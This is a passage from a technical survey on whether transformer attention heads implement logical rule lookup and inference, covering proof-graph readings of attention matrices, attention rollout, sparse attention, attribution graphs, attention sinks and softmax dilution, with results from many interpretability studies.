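A general rule applies to anything that fills the right role. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether attention heads can match roles as well as particular words. They gave Llama3-70B sequences of random words in the pattern ABA or ABB, with two complete examples and a third that lacked its last word. The model completed 95% of them correctly. Yang and colleagues identified three kinds of head:

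- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, attend from the third word of an example to the earlier word that it repeats. Yang and colleagues think they pass on that word's place in the example instead of the word itself.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the last words of the earlier examples and predict the role of the missing word.
- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the current example and return it.

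To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same word had a different role in each. Copying the activity of the first two kinds of head from one prompt to the other changed the answer as their account predicted. Removing the most important heads of any kind soon reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing other heads from the same layers had a similar effect only when almost none were left.

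Symbolic induction heads are mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads in the model, the scores for the two behaviours had a correlation of only 0.13. The output of symbolic induction heads kept some information about the particular words, so the roles are not fully abstract.

This is good evidence that a trained model can apply a pattern to new words, as a rule with variables would require. It is weaker evidence that heads look up implications, because the prompts contain none. The retrieval heads come closest to looking up an implication, with a role as the key and the word that fills it as the value.

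### A verdict in the query-key scores

Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, used queries and keys to judge whether a statement follows from a set of premises. The prompt gives the premises, the statement and a possible answer, "true" or "false". For a single head, they compute

$$S(a) = q_a \cdot k_s$$

where $q_a$ is the query at the answer $a$ and $k_s$ is the key at the end of the statement. The answer with the higher score is the head's verdict. They chose the best heads on 600 examples and tested them on at least 1,000 others. The selected heads were up to 14% more accurate than the model's own output probabilities, including on problems with irrelevant premises.

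The score shows that information about whether the statement is true has reached the end of the statement. It doesn't compare a premise with a rule or show how the model worked out whether the statement is true. Some heads also transferred poorly to other tests. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, one head was 71–80% accurate on one benchmark, where the model itself scored 62–65%. On another benchmark, the head was only 24–45% accurate, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

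Removing the selected heads had small and inconsistent effects. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the ten best heads lowered accuracy on one-step modus ponens from 86.3% to 81.4%, while removing ten random heads lowered it to 84.7% on average. When the problems also contained five irrelevant statements, removing the best heads raised accuracy from 61.1% to 64.5%. A head can therefore be good for reading off the answer without being necessary for the model to produce it.

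### Retrieval or inference?

An induction head copies whatever followed an earlier match. It would do the same for "A implies B", "A likes B" or two neighbouring words in a shopping list, so its success with implications doesn't show that it responds to their meaning. This objection applies to Maltoni and Ferrara's model because the same arrow separated every pair of letters in its training data, so the model never had to distinguish an implication from any other relation.

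The objection is less damaging than it may seem, because a textbook forward-chaining program also looks up the rule A → B and copies its conclusion. This counts as inference mostly because the program may copy B only once A is established. In Maltoni and Ferrara's model, that restriction comes from the whole procedure of writing out a chain, which starts from the premise in the question and continues only from letters it has reached. The completion head alone would presumably turn "K →" into the conclusion of K's rule even if the chain had never reached K.

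Retrieval and inference can be separated with problems where they give different results:

| Change to the problem | Copying what follows A | Applying the implication |
|---|---|---|
| Write "A implies B" as "B if A" | no longer finds B | still derives B from A |
| State that A is false | still returns B | leaves B undetermined |
| Change "A or B implies C" to "A and B implies C", with only A true | still leads from A to C | no longer derives C |

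Reversing a rule from A → B to B → A is a weaker test than changing the word order, because B then no longer follows A in the text and an induction head would also stop returning it. Maltoni and Ferrara's task does require the model to respect direction, because to chain rules it must find the B that starts B → C and ignore the B that ends A → B. But the premise always comes first and at a fixed position, so the model can use position to tell the two Bs apart. Their problems contain no false premises and no connectives other than implication.

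Hong and colleagues ran versions of the other two tests. When they swapped which of A and B was true, the answer changed and the fact-processing heads contributed to the change. The rule was identical in both prompts, so this is evidence of more than copying from it. They tested the connective in Gemma-2-27B. With A true and B false, the answer should start with A if the rule says "or", and with B if it says "and", because B being false then leaves C undetermined. They found two heads that attend to the words "and" and "or" and strongly affect the decision heads. They analyzed this model less thoroughly because of the amount of computation required.

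Neither experiment tests whether a model avoids applying a rule with a single premise when that premise is false. In the "or" problems, D was always true in the question the model had to answer. Even if D had been false, the answer should still have started with D, so its first word can't show whether the model checked that D was true. Mistral-7B solved 96% of the questions about E but only 70% of those about C. Finding a rule may be easier for it than working out which premise is true, but the rule for C is also longer.

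The best current evidence suggests that some heads find the relevant rule, while others supply the truth values and connectives that determine what follows from it. It is reasonable to call the first step "selecting an implication", but modus ponens also requires establishing that the rule's antecedent is true and inferring its consequent.

### A stricter test

Even when an interpretation predicts a model's answers, the model may reach them in another way. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose conditions that an interpretation should meet at every stage of the computation. Let $t_i(x)$ be the network's activity after stage $i$ on input $x$, $h_i$ the operation that the interpretation assigns to that stage, and $\alpha_i$ a function that translates the activity into symbols. One condition is

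$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(t_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{i-1}(x)))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

The first condition is that the symbols read from the network after a stage nearly always match those the interpretation predicts from the symbols before it. The second replaces the network's real activity with activity translated back from the predicted symbols, and requires the network's final answer to stay the same. Two further conditions make the same comparisons for all stages up to a given point, because small errors at each stage can add up.

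Palumbo and colleagues applied these conditions to a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems with 99.76% accuracy. Each problem has ten clauses, such as "x or not y", with up to five variables, and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The clause "x or y" means the same as "if not x, then y", so a program can solve 2-SAT by chaining these implications and looking for a contradiction.

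The transformer instead tries out, in effect, the possible assignments of true and false to the variables, of which there are only 32 for five variables. In the first layer, attention gathers the two parts of each clause at the position of the second part. In the second layer, 34 neurons in the feed-forward block respond to different assignments, and a strong response from any one of them makes the model answer "yes". Someone who looked only at the first layer's attention could easily think that the model was storing implications in order to chain them.

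Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of these neurons. In the simple one, each neuron responds if any assignment from a certain list satisfies the problem. The detailed one uses a decision tree for each neuron and also allows for assignments that reduce its response. The table gives 95% confidence upper bounds on the error rates.

| Test | Gathering clauses | Neurons, simple description | Neurons, detailed description |
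|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted symbols differ from those in the network | 0.004% | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Replacement changes the model's answer | 4.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple description preserves the model's answers better, so it would score higher on a test based only on answers, but it is much worse at predicting what the neurons do. The low error rates for replacement also depend on setting the active neurons to an artificially high level. Without that adjustment, replacement changed 13.5% of answers with the simple description and 24.9% with the detailed one.

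Maltoni and Ferrara's decoding method already translates queries, keys and values into letters. To apply the second condition, they would need to replace the completion head's output with a standard vector for the predicted letter and check that the model still writes the same chain. Broken chains would be the hardest test, because the interpretation would have to specify what the head outputs when no rule matches.

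## The attention matrix as a weighted proof graph

A lookup is at most one step of a proof, but Tarau claims that the attention matrix also shows how the steps fit together. If every attention weight in a causal head is 0 or 1, the head's attention matrix is the adjacency matrix of a proof graph, in which a 1 in row t and column i means that evidence at position i helps to justify the prediction at position t. If the weights are fractions, the proof graph is weighted. Tarau thinks this points to connections with proof nets and probabilistic proof systems, but doesn't develop them.

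### A proof with four statements

Suppose four positions hold the statements A, A → B, B, and "A and B". The first two are given, B follows from them by modus ponens, and the last follows from A and B. The matrix G below is the adjacency matrix of this proof. W is one possible attention matrix for a causal head that imitates the proof using hard attention with ties.

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\\tfrac12&0&\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}$$

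A causal attention matrix is lower-triangular, but not strictly so, because the mask lets each position attend to itself. The first position has nothing else to attend to, so the top left entry is always 1. Tarau describes the matrix as strictly lower-triangular, which would mean that each position depends only on earlier ones, as in G. This description is right if t numbers the predicted token instead of the position that predicts it. Position 3 predicts token 4 from tokens 1 to 3, so moving every row down by one makes the matrix strictly lower-triangular.

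A given statement needs no premises, so its row in G is empty. Softmax doesn't allow empty rows, and in W the given statements attend to themselves, which would be circular if read as justification. We can avoid this by giving each position a separate node in every layer. The link then runs from A in one layer to A in the next, and means only that A is still available.

Since each row sums to 1, a row of zeros and ones has exactly one source. The mask leaves ten entries free in a four-token matrix, which allows 1,024 patterns of zeros and ones, but a single head can produce only 24 of them (1 × 2 × 3 × 4). G isn't one of the 24 because B has two sources. If we treat the rule A → B as the link itself instead of a statement with its own position, A is the only source of B. One hard head can therefore represent a chain of one-premise steps, but not the step to "A and B", which has two premises.

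Ties allow two sources, but they are ambiguous. The row (½, ½, 0, 0) could mean that B needs both statements together or that either would be enough. A proof has to distinguish these cases, for instance by using a single link to join both premises to the conclusion when both are needed. *Perspectives on neural proof nets* (Moot, 2022) describes proof nets as a type of "(hyper)graph" (in a hypergraph, one link can join more than two nodes). A table with one number for each pair of positions cannot represent such links.

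The table also omits the statements. If we replace A → B with B → A at position 2, G stays the same, but the step to B is now invalid. Whether a graph is a proof depends on its labels as well as its links, and an attention matrix supplies only the links. Some of those links don't support anything, since heads often place attention on uninformative tokens, and the absence rules of Friedman and colleagues involve attended features that lower the output.

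### What a fraction could mean

Attention weights are poor measures of the strength of evidence because a weight falls when another key matches equally well, as with the two facts about Anna.

Weighted logic programming offers a more precise reading. Cohen, Simmons and Smith (2010), in *Products of Weighted Logic Programs*, give each axiom a value, and use one operation, ⊗, to combine the values within a proof and another, ⊕, to combine different proofs of the same conclusion. A rule has the form

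$$\text{conclusion} \;\oplus\!=\; \text{premise}_1 \otimes \cdots \otimes \text{premise}_n$$

Ordinary logic is the special case in which values are true or false, ⊗ is "and", and ⊕ is "or". For other choices, suppose two proofs lead from A to C. One goes through B, over links with values 0.5 and 0.4, and the other through D, over links with values 0.5 and 0.2.

| Within a proof | Across proofs | Value of C | Meaning |
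|---|---|---|---|
| and | or | true | C has a proof |
| add | take the minimum | 0.7 | cost of the cheapest proof |
| multiply | take the maximum | 0.2 | probability of the likeliest proof |
| multiply | add | 0.3 | total over all proofs |

Cohen and colleagues attach these values to facts, such as the fact that a link exists. *Coalgebraic Semantics for Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2020) attaches a weight to every clause, which is closer to a weighted implication.

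Attention matches the last row of the table. If we ignore everything in the network except the attention weights, then when one attention layer feeds another, the weights multiply along each route and the products add over routes. *Tensor Logic* (2025) shows the similarity by writing a whole transformer as about a dozen equations in a language based on logic programming. In the equation for a head's output, attention weights multiply values, and the products add up over positions.

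However, the match holds only for rules with a single derived premise. Weighted deduction multiplies the values of joint premises, so if A has value 1 and B has value 0, "A and B" gets 0. The fourth row of W instead takes their weighted sum, which is ½.

The total in the last row of the table isn't always a probability either. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a loop with weight 0.9 lets proofs pass through the same point any number of times, so the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. This can't happen in attention, because every route moves up one layer at a time and every row sums to 1.

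Because each row sums to 1, the weights have one exact reading as probabilities. In a random walk backward from a conclusion, each weight is the probability of choosing that source next. A weight of 0.7 from B to A means that a walk at B goes to A next 70% of the time, not that B is 70% likely if A is true. In Cohen and colleagues' probabilistic graph, by contrast, the weights on the links leaving each point sum to at most 1, so the walk runs forward from the starting point.

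### Attention rollout

Beyond the first layer, a link to a position is a link to a mixture of tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace attention back to the input tokens. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer and mixes the result equally with the identity matrix $I$, which represents what the residual connection carries forward. It then multiplies the layers together:

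$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Entry (i, j) of R is the total weight of all routes from token j to position i, so rollout is a weighted deduction that multiplies the weights along each route and adds the products. The entry is also the probability that a backward walk from i ends at j.

If two layers both have the attention matrix W, the last row of R is about (0.44, 0.06, 0.25, 0.25). Three routes contribute to A's share. One goes straight to A in the upper layer (¼), one goes through B (¼ × ¼), and one stays at the last position before going to A in the lower layer (½ × ¼). The rule A → B gets a seventh as much as A, but the proof needs both, so rollout doesn't measure how necessary a premise is.

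Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing the word with an "unknown" token and recording how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these importance scores, and rollout had 0.71. In the third layer, the correlations were −0.11 and 0.51. They also tried attention flow, which treats weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest possible flow from each token. Its correlation was about the same as rollout's in the last layer and higher in the third, at 0.70.

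The advantage was much smaller in a pretrained DistilBERT model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences. Its last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Both experiments used models without a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours early tokens when there is a mask. This happens because the first position attends only to itself, so a backward walk that reaches it can't leave. With four tokens, twelve layers and attention spread evenly over the unmasked positions, rollout from the last position assigns 92% to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

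Rollout also leaves out most of the network. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for how the model's hidden vectors change. *TensorLens* (2026) includes the feed-forward blocks, normalisation and residual connections by writing each as a linear operation that depends on the input. Such an operation needs one number for each pair of vector entries at each pair of positions. For four tokens with 512 entries each, that is about 4.2 million numbers, compared with 16 in an attention matrix. The resulting graph accounts for far more of the computation but is too large for anyone to read as a proof.

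### What a proof net requires

Tarau's suggested link to proof nets is easier to assess because researchers have built a neural network that produces them. Proof nets come from linear logic, in which a proof must use each premise exactly once. *Neural Proof Nets* (Kogkalidis, Moortgat and Moot, 2020) applies this logic to grammar, where every word contributes once to the meaning of a sentence.

Take the sentence "Anna sees Clara". "Anna" and "Clara" are noun phrases (NP). The verb has the type NP ⊸ NP ⊸ S, which means that it uses up two noun phrases and produces a sentence (S). Building a proof net takes three steps:

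1. Break every type into its parts and mark each part as supplied or needed. The names supply two NPs. The verb needs two NPs and supplies an S, which the goal needs.
2. Match each supplied part with a needed part of the same type, using every part once.
3. Check that the resulting graph is connected and has no loops.

The second step fails for "the Mad Hatter offered" because the verb needs more noun phrases than the sentence supplies. Both possible matchings for "Anna sees Clara" pass the check, but in one of them Clara sees Anna, so a parser also has to learn which matching gives the sentence's meaning.

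The matching for one type can be written as a table with a row for each needed part and a column for each supplied part, where every row and every column contains exactly one 1. Softmax guarantees only that the rows sum to 1. In W, the column for A sums to 2, because A supports itself, B and "A and B". Linear logic would not allow this reuse of A, though ordinary logic allows a premise to be used any number of times in a proof. Attention matrices therefore don't generally tend to form the matching that a proof net requires.

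Kogkalidis and colleagues add constraints that attention lacks. Their network first predicts a type for each word. It then scores each possible match with a dot product, as attention does, and rescales the rows and columns of the score table in turn until both sum to about 1 (Sinkhorn normalisation). Each type has its own table, so the network can't match an NP with an S. A separate algorithm checks whether the result is a valid proof net.

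On written Dutch, the full analysis was correct for 67.6% of test sentences, compared with 30.4% for an older parser whose output was converted to the same format. Accuracy rose to 85.4% when the correct types were supplied, so most errors came from the types rather than the matching. This shows that dot-product scores can encode the links of a proof, but the network was trained on the correct links, which a language model trained to predict the next token does not receive.

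### Recovering reasoning trees

In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary attention patterns contain a proof's structure by trying to recover reasoning trees from them. For each problem, a classifier had to pick out the statements needed for the answer, then place them at the right height in the tree. It compared each attention pattern with its nearest neighbours among labelled examples, a method that limits how much the classifier can learn about the task. A score of 0 means it did no better than with an untrained model's attention, and 100 is perfect.

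In one task, GPT-2 had to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. Without fine-tuning it couldn't do this, and its attention revealed little about the tree. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was over 91% for every k from 1 to 8. The scores were 77 to 94 for finding the k smallest numbers and 88 to 98 for then picking out the answer.

The results were more mixed for LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on ProofWriter, a set of problems with facts and rules in English. These are the results for problems that take one reasoning step, with four solved examples in the prompt:

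| Statements in the problem | Model's accuracy | Score for finding the needed statements | Score for placing them in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 45 | 93 |
| 12 | 91% | 26 | 78 |
| 24 | 86% | 9 | 80 |

With 24 statements, the model usually answered correctly, although its attention barely showed which statements mattered. On school science questions, the score for finding the needed statements from its attention was 97, but the model got only 56% of the questions right.

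The placement scores are less impressive than they look because Hou and colleagues kept only ProofWriter problems with trees of depth 0 or 1, so placing a statement meant choosing between two heights. The lower statements are probably facts and the upper one a rule, in which case the word "if" could be enough to tell them apart.

More importantly for the proof-graph reading, the classifier used attention between each statement and the question or, for GPT-2, attention from the last token, averaged over all heads. Its input did not include the links between statements. Every tree had at most one node at each height above the bottom, so the heights alone determined its shape. The study therefore shows that attention carries information about which statements a problem needs and in what order, but not that a link in the matrix corresponds to a step in the proof.

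Hou and colleagues checked that GPT-2 used some of this information. When they removed heads that focus on numbers of a particular rank, accuracy dropped sharply once they had removed 10% of heads. Removing 40% of heads, starting with those that focus on particular positions, made little difference. For LLaMA, the evidence is correlational. Across groups of problems, accuracy correlated more strongly with the placement score (0.71) than with the score for finding statements (0.27).

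### Rebuilding the graph by experiment

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Kim and colleagues looked for the links by changing attention weights and observing the effect. They trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next point on a path between them. This is equivalent to searching for a proof with one-premise rules, such as "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur". The analysed models had six layers with one head each and no causal mask, so their attention matrices weren't lower-triangular.

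For each input, they tested each attention weight in the model by setting it to 0 and, separately, raising it to the largest value in its row. They marked the link as important if either change had a large enough effect on the answer or on important links in the last layer. Next, they changed parts of the input to find out what information in the query and key had produced each link. Finally, they kept only links that connected to the output through other links they could explain. The result is close to what Tarau describes, with important links and labels for what each end contains. The method also takes a lot of computation, since six layers and 128 tokens give 98,304 weights to test for each input.

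The method explained almost all examples from the trained models and did not find the same structure in an untrained one. The models used an algorithm that Saparov and colleagues call path merging. For each point, the model stores a set of points reachable from it, and a layer merges the sets of two points. For example, if 3 is reachable from 1, and 5 from 3, the model records that 5 is reachable from 1. In logical terms, it combines A → B and B → C into A → C.

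This is valid reasoning, but the proof graph has a different shape from the one the implication reading suggests. The model derives new implications for all points at once, rather than deriving B from an established A and then moving on to C. The length of the paths it covers can double with each layer, whereas the model in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* climbs only one level of a tree per layer.

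The experiments also gave a reason not to judge a link's importance by its weight. In some layers, a token attended strongly to every token except the one that supplied the information, so a graph that kept only the heaviest links would have omitted the important one. Because of this pattern, Saparov and colleagues raised weights as well as setting them to 0.

### Different weights, same output

A head can also produce the same output from different graphs. Suppose three positions have the one-entry values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both give an output of 1. The second position is the weakest source in the first graph and the strongest in the second, but later components receive only the head's output, not its weights, so this difference cannot affect them.

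*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that in long texts, different attention weights can commonly produce the same output. The output is a weighted average of value vectors, and when there are more positions than entries in each vector, some vectors must be linear combinations of others. With $n$ visible positions and value vectors of $d_v$ entries, the weights can change in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions without affecting the output, even if they must stay positive and sum to 1. For 512 positions and the common size of 64 entries, there are at least 447 such directions.

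A graph with weights of 0 and 1 is less vulnerable. Weight can't move away from positions that have none, so different weights can give the same output only if the selected value is a weighted average of other values. In the example, (0, 1, 0) could become (½, 0, ½) because 1 is halfway between 0 and 2, but (1, 0, 0) has no alternative.

A head's queries and keys determine one observable set of weights for each input, so the theorem doesn't make the attention matrix arbitrary. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the size of the keys, which Brunner and colleagues' analysis leaves out, also matters. But part of a weight may have no effect on the output, so the matrix alone can't show which links the output depends on.

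Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the attention matrix that has no effect on the output, and they call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removed a peak of attention on separator tokens in the middle layers. However, effective attention weights can be negative, so they can't be read as probabilities. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights positive and summing to 1.

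A related ambiguity affects the labels of the graph. Attention scores depend only on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so for any invertible matrix $M$ we can replace $W_Q$ with $M W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(M^{-1})^\top W_K$:

$$(M W_Q)^\top (M^{-1})^\top W_K = W_Q^\top M^\top (M^\top)^{-1} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$$

Every query and key changes, but every attention weight stays the same. (Some position encodings restrict the choice of $M$.) We therefore can't say that the third entry of a key stands for "the question is about Anna", since an equivalent model could spread that information over all the entries. Labels have to describe queries and keys jointly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for such labels by splitting the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts. A head's score is high when query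 and key features line up within one of these parts.

### Attention with real zeros

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0, so every attention graph contains every link that the mask allows. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed this by adding a gate to each link of a trained model. The gate $g_{ij}$ is either 0 or 1 and multiplies the ordinary attention weight:

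$$g_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij} A_{ij} v_j$$

Further training then closed as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction error near its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. For 64-token texts, GPT-2 has between five and nine links left per head, depending on whether the total includes masked pairs.

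Most rows in GPT-2's matrices are therefore empty. This removes one difference between W and G, because a statement taken as given no longer needs a source, and a head with no match can return nothing. A row can also keep several links, so a step can have several premises.

Positions still compete for weight with gates, because the softmax runs over all visible positions before the gates apply. A position with a closed gate can therefore reduce the weights on the remaining links. The graph would show no link from that position, even though its key affects the output.

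The sparse models were easier to analyse. Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. Depending on the task, the sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer links between components. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the remaining heads showed the regular pattern of induction heads.

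These graphs describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need for fine-tuning as the method's main limitation. Another approach sets most of the network's weights to zero, rather than most of its attention links. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar loss, but the survey describes the training as unstable and hard to scale.

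### Graphs whose nodes have names

Sparse attention improves the links, but the nodes are still positions. In attribution graphs, the nodes are features, each with a description such as "name of aunt or uncle". A link measures how much one feature contributes to another on a particular prompt. Early versions treated the attention pattern as fixed and did not explain it. To explain it, Kamath and colleagues split each link between features in neighbouring layers among the heads that carry it, and explained each head's attention score by pairs of features, as in the "Aunt Mary Sue" example.

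In the notation used earlier for features, one head's share of the link from feature $b$ at position $j$ to feature $c$ at position $i$ is

$$f_b(x_j)\, f_c(x_i)\, \big(d_c^\top W_O W_V d_b\big)\, A_{ij}$$

The attention weight is only one factor in this product, so a link can be close to zero despite heavy attention. A link can also be negative if the head writes something that counts against feature $c$, but an attention matrix can't show negative links.

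One of their examples shows why it matters which head carries a link. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the question has "red" instead. The features behind each answer get strong input from the word "banana", so a graph without head labels would look much the same in both cases. But the links go through different heads, some of which attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

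Of these graphs, this one comes closest to a proof graph because its nodes have readable labels, its links have signs, and experiments can test them. Some nodes, though, are error nodes, which stand for whatever the features don't capture in the model's vectors. In the question about the end of the Second World War, these nodes hid where the "correct answer" features came from. The method also explains each position's score separately, so researchers still have to compare scores by hand to find out why a head attended to one position and not another.

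Attention also adds together the contributions from its sources, so the graph doesn't show whether a conclusion needs all of them or only one. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene more strongly to turn "No" into "Yes" than to turn "Yes" into "No". They suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that the model answers "Yes" only if every check succeeds. That would be a rule with several premises, but confirming it would require switching off the heads one at a time and in combination.

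## What a single head cannot express as rule selection

A program that applies rules does nothing when no rule applies. It ignores rules irrelevant to the question, applies a rule only when all its premises hold, and can use each conclusion as a premise for the next step. A single softmax head has trouble with all four behaviors, although some of these problems have simple fixes.

### When no rule applies

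When no key matches, a head often attends to a default token with a small value vector. This token, which the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) calls an attention sink, is usually the first one. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the first token in an ordinary language model received an average of 46.7% of the attention across layers, and 83% in one layer.

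*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two heads from earlier studies that switch on and off in this way. Each resembles a rule that does nothing until its condition holds. One, in the language model Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. The other, in Llama 2-7B, is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

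A sink sets a minimum standard for a match. Suppose the sink has score $b$ and a value of zero, one key has score $s$, and all other scores are far lower. The key's weight is then

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + e^b} = \sigma(s - b)$$

which is the formula for sigmoid attention. If the sink scores 10, a key at 14 gets a weight of 0.98 and a key at 6 gets 0.02. The sink doesn't stop applicable clauses from competing, though, and two keys at 14 still get just under 0.5 each.

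Ran-Milo proved that softmax attention needs a sink for one simple task. Each text contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the first, and at every other position it must output zero. If a one-layer model gave an ordinary token noticeable weight where the output should be zero, that token's value would have to be almost zero, but then the token couldn't affect the average at the trigger. The model must therefore put nearly all its attention on the first token, the sink, everywhere except at the trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

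The same task needs no sink with ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with 0 and divides by the number of positions instead of by the total score. Small models that Ran-Milo trained on the task formed sinks under softmax but not under ReLU, as predicted. The theorems cover attention-only networks that receive explicit labels for the first token and the trigger. They show that normalisation is enough to produce a sink, but a language model's sinks may have other causes too.

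Qiu and colleagues removed most of the sink by giving each head a gate:

$$r_i' = \sigma(W_g x_i) \odot r_i$$

Each entry of the gate lies between 0 and 1, so a head can reduce its output to almost nothing wherever its attention goes. With the gate, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and a simpler gate with one number per head reached 5.79 while adding only 1.6 million parameters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the first token kept 30.1% of the attention when all heads shared the same gate values. That fits the rule reading, since heads with different conditions need to switch off at different times.

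However, a gate can open even when no rule matches, because it depends only on the vector at the current position. It also acts after softmax and leaves the normalisation unchanged, as *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes about a gate of this kind. Suppose the prompt about Anna, Anton and Clara ends by asking where Boris lives. The gate opens because the question requires a lookup, and the head returns a mixture of facts about the other three. A sink could prevent this because its score competes with those of the actual clauses. So could the gates of Draye and colleagues, which depend on the query and the key together. Qiu and colleagues' gate could prevent it only if an earlier layer had detected that the prompt doesn't mention Boris.

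The gate may also help with long texts. On RULER, a long-context test, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens, while the ordinary model scored 31.7. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cautions that many newer systems handle much longer texts and have a different architecture.

### When irrelevant rules are added

A rule that doesn't apply should not affect the output, but attention gives every key some weight. Suppose one clause matches the query and $n$ irrelevant clauses each score 0.

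| Irrelevant clauses | Weight on a match with score 4 | Score needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 9.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 16.0 |

The required score grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so a head can resist a great deal of dilution if its scores can become large enough. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that there is always a limit. If the highest and lowest of $n$ scores differ by at most $\delta$, every weight satisfies

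$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le A_{ij} \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

They also showed that $\delta$ is bounded in a given transformer whose input vectors come from a finite set. Attention only averages vectors and feed-forward blocks are continuous functions, so the queries and keys stay within a fixed range however long the text is. So in every head that attends to the whole text, all the weights approach 0 as the text grows.

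The text length at which dilution matters depends on the spread $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$ on about 4,000 tokens of code. In Gemma 2B, it averaged 5.69 across heads, and a head with that spread can put at most 7% of its attention on any one of 4,000 tokens. The largest spread in that model was 14.78, at which a single token could keep half the attention in a text of up to about 2.6 million tokens. One head in Gemma 7B had a spread of 32.74, enough for over 100 trillion tokens. If these spreads are typical, dilution seriously limits the average head, but the sharpest heads could look up a single rule in any text a model is likely to process.

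A head can fail long before it reaches the theoretical limit if training never required larger scores. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one head to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention was sharp on sets of that size but spread out as the researchers repeatedly doubled the number of items. Switching a trained head to hard attention is risky because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score. They suggest adjusting how sharp softmax is while the model runs instead.

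Dilution breaks monotonicity by letting irrelevant clauses remove a conclusion. For a fixed query, adding a key can never raise the weight of an existing one, a property that Ran-Milo's proof also uses. Suppose a later layer accepts a conclusion only if its weight is above 0.1. With a match at score 4, the 492nd irrelevant clause removes the conclusion. Learning that Tweety is a penguin is a reason to withdraw the conclusion that Tweety can fly, but these clauses can be unrelated to the conclusion. Competition can also produce sensible exceptions, as when "twitter" suppresses a GPT-2 feature for web addresses, but the formula does not distinguish the two cases.

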